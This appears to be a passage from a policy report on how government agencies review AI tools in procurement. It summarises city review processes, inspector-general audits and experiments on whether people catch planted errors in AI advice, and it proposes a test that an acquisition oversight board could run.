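An IT director, whom Johnson and colleagues call Adrian, said that the city had little control over small purchases and often could not see what its departments were doing. A city employee once used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent. The tool could have exposed residents' information or other government business, and the vendor could have used that data to improve its models. An evaluator who uploads a bid to a free summarising tool would create a similar risk.

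Gifts can include much more powerful systems. According to the study, Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology as a philanthropic donation. Federal agencies can also receive AI they didn't ask for. GAO reports that GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance and the vendor added a chatbot, although GSA had set no requirement for one. An acquisition office could get a bid-summary feature the same way, through an update to the software it already uses to store proposals.

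Better contracts help only with tools that go through contracting. Several cities had adopted templates from the GovAI Coalition, which promotes local governments' interests in AI. Its AI FactSheet is a form for vendors to describe their AI's training data, test conditions and performance. Its Vendor Agreement would require companies to plan for incidents, fix them, and let governments monitor and audit the AI. The templates are optional, and most of the cities planned to choose individual items from them. When an employee signed up for a free tool, the city usually accepted the vendor's own terms, so none of the template language applied.

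Three of the seven cities had therefore set up an AI review separate from ordinary procurement. An employee who wants an AI tool fills in a form or opens a request, and trained IT staff or a committee assess the risks. Reviewers can then ask the vendor for changes, and in some cities they can impose rules on use, public reporting or regular monitoring. Because the process does not depend on price, it can cover free tools and donations.

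The review still depends on someone submitting the request. An employee called Hana in the study was fairly confident that her city would catch new AI systems, because it had put the review inside an online procurement system that staff had used for years. Most of the other cities lacked such a central system. An acquisition office has an advantage because its staff already use procurement software every day. It could add a question about AI to the evaluation plan and ask it again when evaluators submit their findings. Evaluators could still lie, but they would be unlikely to forget to report their use of AI.

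Staff who can review a tool also may not know what to ask. One procurement specialist told the researchers, "I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI." Vendors often didn't provide basic information unless the city requested it. When one city bought a chatbot, its staff and the vendor never discussed the risk that the chatbot would give residents false information. Some cities sought help from universities, paid consultants or other governments, but employees in smaller cities were less likely to know what help was available.

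Cities also had to sign contracts before they could try some products, because these were behind paywalls. Once problems appeared, several employees regretted the terms they had accepted. One contract allowed the city only five support calls. A federal acquisition office that wants to test a tool on old proposals should arrange the test before it signs.

The study's sample was weighted towards large cities because the researchers recruited through their own professional contacts and then through participants' introductions. They did not interview vendors or residents, and they held the interviews when most cities were only beginning to set up AI reviews. The descriptions of how tools bypass review are still convincing, because they follow from written price limits that the researchers checked in the cities' handbooks. The interviews can't show how many tools went unreviewed or how much harm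 those tools caused.

### Whether review bodies improve decisions

None of these audits or interviews measures whether a review body leads to better acquisition decisions. Inspectors general mostly check whether an agency has the required officers, policies and approvals. In early 2025, for example, the Department of Homeland Security had a Chief AI Officer, several working groups and a task force, but its inspector general still wanted better governance, according to Biometric Update's *DHS's compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. FedScoop reported that the Energy Department set up a High-Impact AI Working Group. In December 2025, the department's inspector general warned that the department had no framework covering all its AI and needed clearer lines of authority, according to MeriTalk.

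In July 2026, the inspector general's office at the Department of Health and Human Services announced an audit of whether the department had established proper governance for AI (HHS OIG, 2026). The audit may reveal more about how the department's review process works, but a finding that governance exists would not show that it prevents mistakes.

The number of tools an agency stops can also be a misleading measure of how strict its reviews are. The Small Business Administration listed 21 AI uses in an internal inventory in 2024. By March 2025, it had shut down, paused or never launched all of them, FedScoop reported. Officials described a general pause to check compliance with new executive orders and to reflect any new priorities. The agency had also changed its chief information officer several times. Nothing in the account suggests that a board had judged the uses one by one and found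 them unsafe.

GSA could provide better evidence fairly easily, because its directive requires the AI Safety Team to record its decisions and reasons. It could publish how many requests the team refused or changed, and how long each one took. But a high refusal rate could mean either careful reviewers or bad requests. An acquisition office would learn more by checking findings from past evaluations against the proposals, and comparing the error rates of tools that a board had reviewed with those of tools it had not.

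## Experiments on whether people catch AI errors

An oversight board can approve, log and monitor a tool, but it still relies on evaluators to notice when the tool is wrong. Researchers can test whether people notice by planting mistakes in AI output and counting how many of them are found. Nobody appears to have published such a test with government officials evaluating bids, so an acquisition office has to rely on studies of people who score lessons, screen proposals or diagnose patients. People in these studies typically catch some errors and miss many, and a missed error seems to do less harm when reviewers have already formed their own view.

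### Experts checking AI scores

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, studied a task that resembles scoring a technical proposal. They asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on each of ten criteria. The participants first scored each video alone. They then saw an AI tool's score and reasons for each criterion, rated how far they agreed, and could change their own score. The researchers had replaced some of the AI scores with wrong ones that were at least two points off the original. They warned participants that the assistant could be wrong but did not mention the planted errors.

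The experts disagreed with the tool in 44 percent of the cases where it showed one of the 26 valid planted errors, and with 10 percent of its correct scores. They caught harsh errors less often than generous ones (40 percent compared with 51 percent), and small errors less often than large ones.

If evaluators checked AI-drafted findings equally well, and five out of 100 were wrong, they would catch about two of the five and object to nine or ten correct ones. Most of their objections would be mistaken, so a long list of rejected drafts would not prove that they were finding the real errors.

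The planted errors had much less effect on the experts' own scores. The experts changed only 21 percent of their ratings after seeing a planted error, and about a sixth of those changes (roughly 11 of the 312 ratings) moved towards the wrong AI score. An evaluator who starts from an AI draft has no earlier score of their own, so an error they miss is more likely to end up in the evaluation.

Seeing the AI's real scores may also have helped. The experts' average error on those items fell from 0.87 points to 0.73, and the tool flagged a mistake about DNA replication that all 12 experts had missed. But no comparison group scored the videos a second time without AI, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. The researcher who set the correct answers had also seen the AI's comments. The improvement was smaller, at 0.08 to 0.10 points, when measured against the experts' first-round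 consensus.

### Screening proposals with AI advice

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 innovation proposals. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation without reasons, and some saw one with a written rationale.

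Evaluators with AI were 19 percent more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially recommendations to reject. Evaluators who saw only the AI's recommendations and those who also saw written rationales both made better decisions than people working alone. The rationales made evaluators follow the AI more but did not improve their decisions further. Persuasive writing and consistency across the criteria drove the agreement, which suggests that evaluators took a coherent rationale as a sign that the AI was right.

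This result is worrying for tools that draft descriptions of weaknesses in bids, because language models write coherent criticism whether or not the proposal supports it. Lane and colleagues also warn that the rationales may lead people to reject unconventional ideas with high potential. In a competition, this would probably most hurt the company with an unusual technical approach.

Careful reading may offer some protection. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), an earlier account of the research, used mouse tracking to measure how closely evaluators engaged with the AI's advice to fail a proposal on objective criteria. Closer engagement was associated with more overrides. But people who already doubted the advice may have spent longer on it, so making evaluators look for longer might not increase overrides.

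AI screening has saved time on applications, but the savings may not carry over to bids. According to MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows*, an AI tool halved the time needed to screen more than 2,900 applications, which would otherwise have taken over 190 hours. The organisation says quality did not fall and novice reviewers benefited most. Without the tool, however, each application would have taken only about four minutes, far less than it takes to evaluate a proposal of several hundred pages.

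### The Air Force contracting paper

*Augmented Acquisition* (Haroun, 2026), a paper in the Naval Postgraduate School's 2026 acquisition symposium proceedings, describes AI tools developed with the Air Force's 39th Contracting Squadron at Incirlik Air Base in Türkiye. It resembles the missing test with contracting officers only at first glance. All three authors work for Eudia, which makes the tools.

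The paper reports lower error rates in documents and more confident staff after about five months of use, but it describes no controlled user test and does not give the number of participants, the error rates or a comparison group. It estimates time savings of 31 percent for simple purchases and 43 percent for competitive source selections. From the target times the paper uses as a baseline, this would cut a simple purchase from 30 days to about 21 and a source selection from 240 days to about 137. These estimates are the vendor's projections, which are weak evidence for saving more than 100 days.

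The main tool's design is more promising than the evidence for it. Contracting staff write a document themselves, so they have thought about it before the AI comments. The software then checks it for problems, such as a missing clause or a sole-source justification that mentions market research without citing the report. Officers may still stop looking for problems the software did not flag. Haroun could test this fairly easily by giving officers old documents with known faults, some with the tool and some without, and counting the faults they miss.

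### What wrong advice does to doctors

Medical researchers have done more of these tests. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70 percent did. The researchers randomly assigned physicians to receive either accurate suggestions or suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. Those assigned to the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course did not fully protect physicians from the errors, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because everyone had taken it.

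Experience in the subject helps more visibly. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave correct ratings 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. An acquisition office could build the same trust by accident if a new tool performs well on its first few competitions.

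Other evidence is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which researchers compared notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's help. The researchers could not reliably tell the two sets of notes apart, so the physicians do not seem to have simply adopted what the chatbot wrote. The comparison doesn't show that they would have caught a serious mistake.

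Checking a draft can also remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of software for clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. Clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note. They had particular trouble with omissions, because they had to notice what was not on the page. The clinicians had at least been present at the appointment, whereas an evaluator who reads only an AI summary of a bid has never seen the material it leaves out.

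### Selective trust in biased advice

People can also distrust good advice while still being influenced by bad advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In summer 2023, they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. They received a payment that depended on how an applicant they had chosen performed.

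About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Both were conventional prediction models, not language models. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI about equally often. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, while the generic AI shifted choices against women and Italians. Human oversight therefore did not prevent the AI's discrimination, even after a warning.

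Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, though, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and said they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well. Evaluators are in a similar position because a contract's results may take years to appear.

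Gaudeul and colleagues cite earlier Dutch research in which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc distinguish two kinds of bad reliance on advice. Automation bias is deferring to advice because it comes from a machine, and "selective adherence" is following advice when it fits what one already believes. In the Dutch experiments, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They did not defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert, but they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance from either source when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern did not appear in a later version with civil servants, run soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm.

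In source selection, selective adherence might mean that an evaluator who doubts an unfamiliar company accepts an AI-drafted weakness about it, but carefully checks the same criticism of the incumbent. The overall override rate could still look acceptable, so a board would notice the problem only by comparing how often evaluators reject drafts about different types of bidder.

### Which remedies help

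The remedies have very different amounts of evidence behind them, and the best-supported one takes the most time.

| Remedy | Evidence | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the AI output | Reduces over-reliance | A full evaluation, plus the comparison |
| Give a source for each claim | Probably helps when checking is quick | Minutes for each finding |
| Add a written explanation | Can increase agreement without improving decisions | Very little at first, but more if people check it |
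| Plant test errors | Measures how well people check; not shown here to improve it | Preparing the errors and running the test |
| Add a second reviewer | Plausible, but depends on independence | Up to twice the reviewing time |

Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that people rely less on wrong AI advice if they have to decide before seeing it. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes document-review software that shows the AI's evaluation only after reviewers complete their own. It displays the two side by side, with excerpts from the source.

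With this method, evaluators still have to do all the original work. Using AI as a second reader might improve the evaluation but would not clear a backlog. That drawback seems acceptable for findings about bidders. Starting from an AI summary is easier to justify for early market research, where one error rarely changes a decision.

*Trusting the Tool* also helps explain why rationales failed in the proposal-screening experiment. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* similarly reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

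A claim that a bidder has "limited capacity" is easy to check if it links to page 112, but a fluent paragraph explaining the claim mainly makes it easier to believe. These findings support using evidence tags and the HAAF's judgment anchors, although neither source tested them in acquisition. Links are much less useful for catching information the AI left out.

*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) examined about 7,000 AI checks of individual fields in 200 funding applications. On average, 76 percent needed no human intervention, because the AI was right or had made an obvious mistake such as misplacing a digit. But staff must still spend at least a little time looking at each result to know whether it is correct, so an office could not use this figure to skip three-quarters of its checks.

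If one reviewer catches 44 percent of errors and a second independently catches the same share, together they catch about 69 percent. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. For example, all 12 experts missed the mistake about DNA replication. Two evaluators who read the same AI draft may also make the same mistake.

The La Caixa Foundation in Spain used AI to screen out about one in six applications to a biomedical research programme, and two people checked whether each rejection was fair, according to Science|Business. This protects applicants from unfair rejection by the AI, but not from competing against weak applications that it wrongly let through.

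A second AI model would be cheaper but has its own biases. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human reviewers gave AI-written and human-written research proposals similar scores. Two AI reviewers scored the AI-written proposals about one point higher, and did not particularly favor those written by their own company's models. Bidders who wrote their own proposals could therefore lose points, and an office could not solve this by choosing a different model from the one another bidder had used.

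A test that uses planted errors is useful only if the errors resemble real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers that used 100 errors created in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy to catch, and making better errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. An acquisition office could likewise delete a bidder's recovery time from an otherwise accurate summary.

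Experimenters should also plant errors in work that people do without AI, to give a fair baseline. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an earlier experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. If evaluators miss as many errors without AI, an AI tool may not be making matters worse.

### Ben Green's case against relying on human review

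In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 laws, policies and other documents from around the world (Green, 2021). Some restricted fully automated decisions, some emphasised human discretion, and some demanded "meaningful" human involvement. They generally assumed that people could oversee algorithms, although most research suggested that people could not do so reliably. Green thinks governments should have to show that human oversight works before relying on it.

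Green also argues that a weak safeguard can be worse than none, because it makes a bad tool look acceptable. An agency can praise the software for being more accurate than its staff, then answer critics by promising that staff will correct it. When something goes wrong, the person who used the tool takes the blame. After a false facial recognition match led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. Green thinks the chief and the vendors bore more of the responsibility, because they had chosen to use a system with known problems.

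An acquisition office could easily repeat this pattern if its leaders bought a tool that drafts 300 findings in an afternoon, gave evaluators two days to check them, and blamed whoever signed a false one.

Green's alternative has two stages. First, the agency has to explain in writing why the decision should involve the algorithm at all, and provide evidence that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. Researchers could start with laboratory tests on members of the public and then test the professionals who would use the tool. In the second stage, the public or a democratically accountable body has to review and approve the agency's report before anyone uses the algorithm. Green suggests that federal agencies adapt the notice-and-comment process they use for regulations.

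Green would also give algorithms a smaller role in decisions that need more discretion. Checking whether a form is attached needs little discretion, but choosing between a cheaper bid and a technically better one needs a lot, so people should make that choice without an algorithm unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps them.

Experiments since 2021 give some support to the view that agencies can design review to work better and measure whether it does. Lane and colleagues found that people with AI made better screening decisions than people without it, and the experts in the *EduPanel* study rarely moved their scores towards a planted error. Human oversight also has purposes besides catching mistakes. The legal article *Better together* connects it with accountability and empathy, and a losing bidder needs an official who can answer for the decision.

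Green accepts that better design could help but says how much is an open question. Green also argues that even excellent review would not justify a tool with an unjust purpose. That objection is strong against police surveillance but much weaker against software that summarises bids, where the main concerns are accuracy and equal treatment. Green's demand for evidence before use is harder to answer. The HAAF's Gate B, for example, tests the tool on realistic documents but does not test whether evaluators notice its errors. A board could require both tests.

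Before a tool's first live use, an office could publish the test method, the number of participants and the share of errors they caught, and invite public comments. Requiring public approval of every tool would be slow. The office can't publish the bids it used for testing, and it should keep the planted examples private so that it can reuse them.

### A test an oversight board could run

None of these experiments reproduces source selection, where trained evaluators discuss their findings as a team and a lawyer may have to defend those findings. Expertise should help, as it did for the radiologists. Team discussion might help too, especially if evaluators read the proposal separately first. The threat of a protest could make evaluators more careful, or lead them to write longer justifications for findings they never checked. An office can test these effects with its own staff.

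*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) provides four measures that a board could use:

| | AI finding is right | AI finding is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator accepts it | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence |
| Evaluator rejects it | Detrimental override | Corrective override |

A board should look at all four, because more overrides are not always better. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 firms in which managers who appeared to make more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations had worse average hires. The review also recommends comparing people working alone, people given an AI prediction without a rationale, and people given a rationale linked to evidence. It recommends recording how long they take and how serious their errors are.

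An acquisition office could run the test on old proposals that the participants have never seen. One group would evaluate them without AI, another would start from AI drafts, and a third would write its own findings before seeing the drafts. The drafts should contain planted errors, including invented weaknesses, false strengths and omissions. Planting errors in a live competition would be reckless, because one that nobody caught could affect a real award.

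The board also has to decide how many drafts should contain errors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians, put deliberate errors in three of six cases. That gives researchers plenty of errors to study, but evaluators who find errors in half the drafts will probably become suspicious. A test with one error in 20 drafts would be closer to normal work, though it would take much longer.

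Small tests give only rough estimates. If six evaluators each saw ten planted errors and caught 44 percent overall, the true rate could plausibly be from about 32 to 57 percent, and the range would be wider if some evaluators were much better than others. From a test this size, the board could tell whether its staff caught nearly all errors or almost none, but not which of two similar interfaces worked better.

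The board should record each person's findings before and after the team meets, to see whether discussion removes errors or spreads them. It should also run at least one session with the page count and time limit of a real competition. If evaluators catch most errors in training but few under a normal deadline, the board should allow more time for checking or stop using the tool to draft findings.
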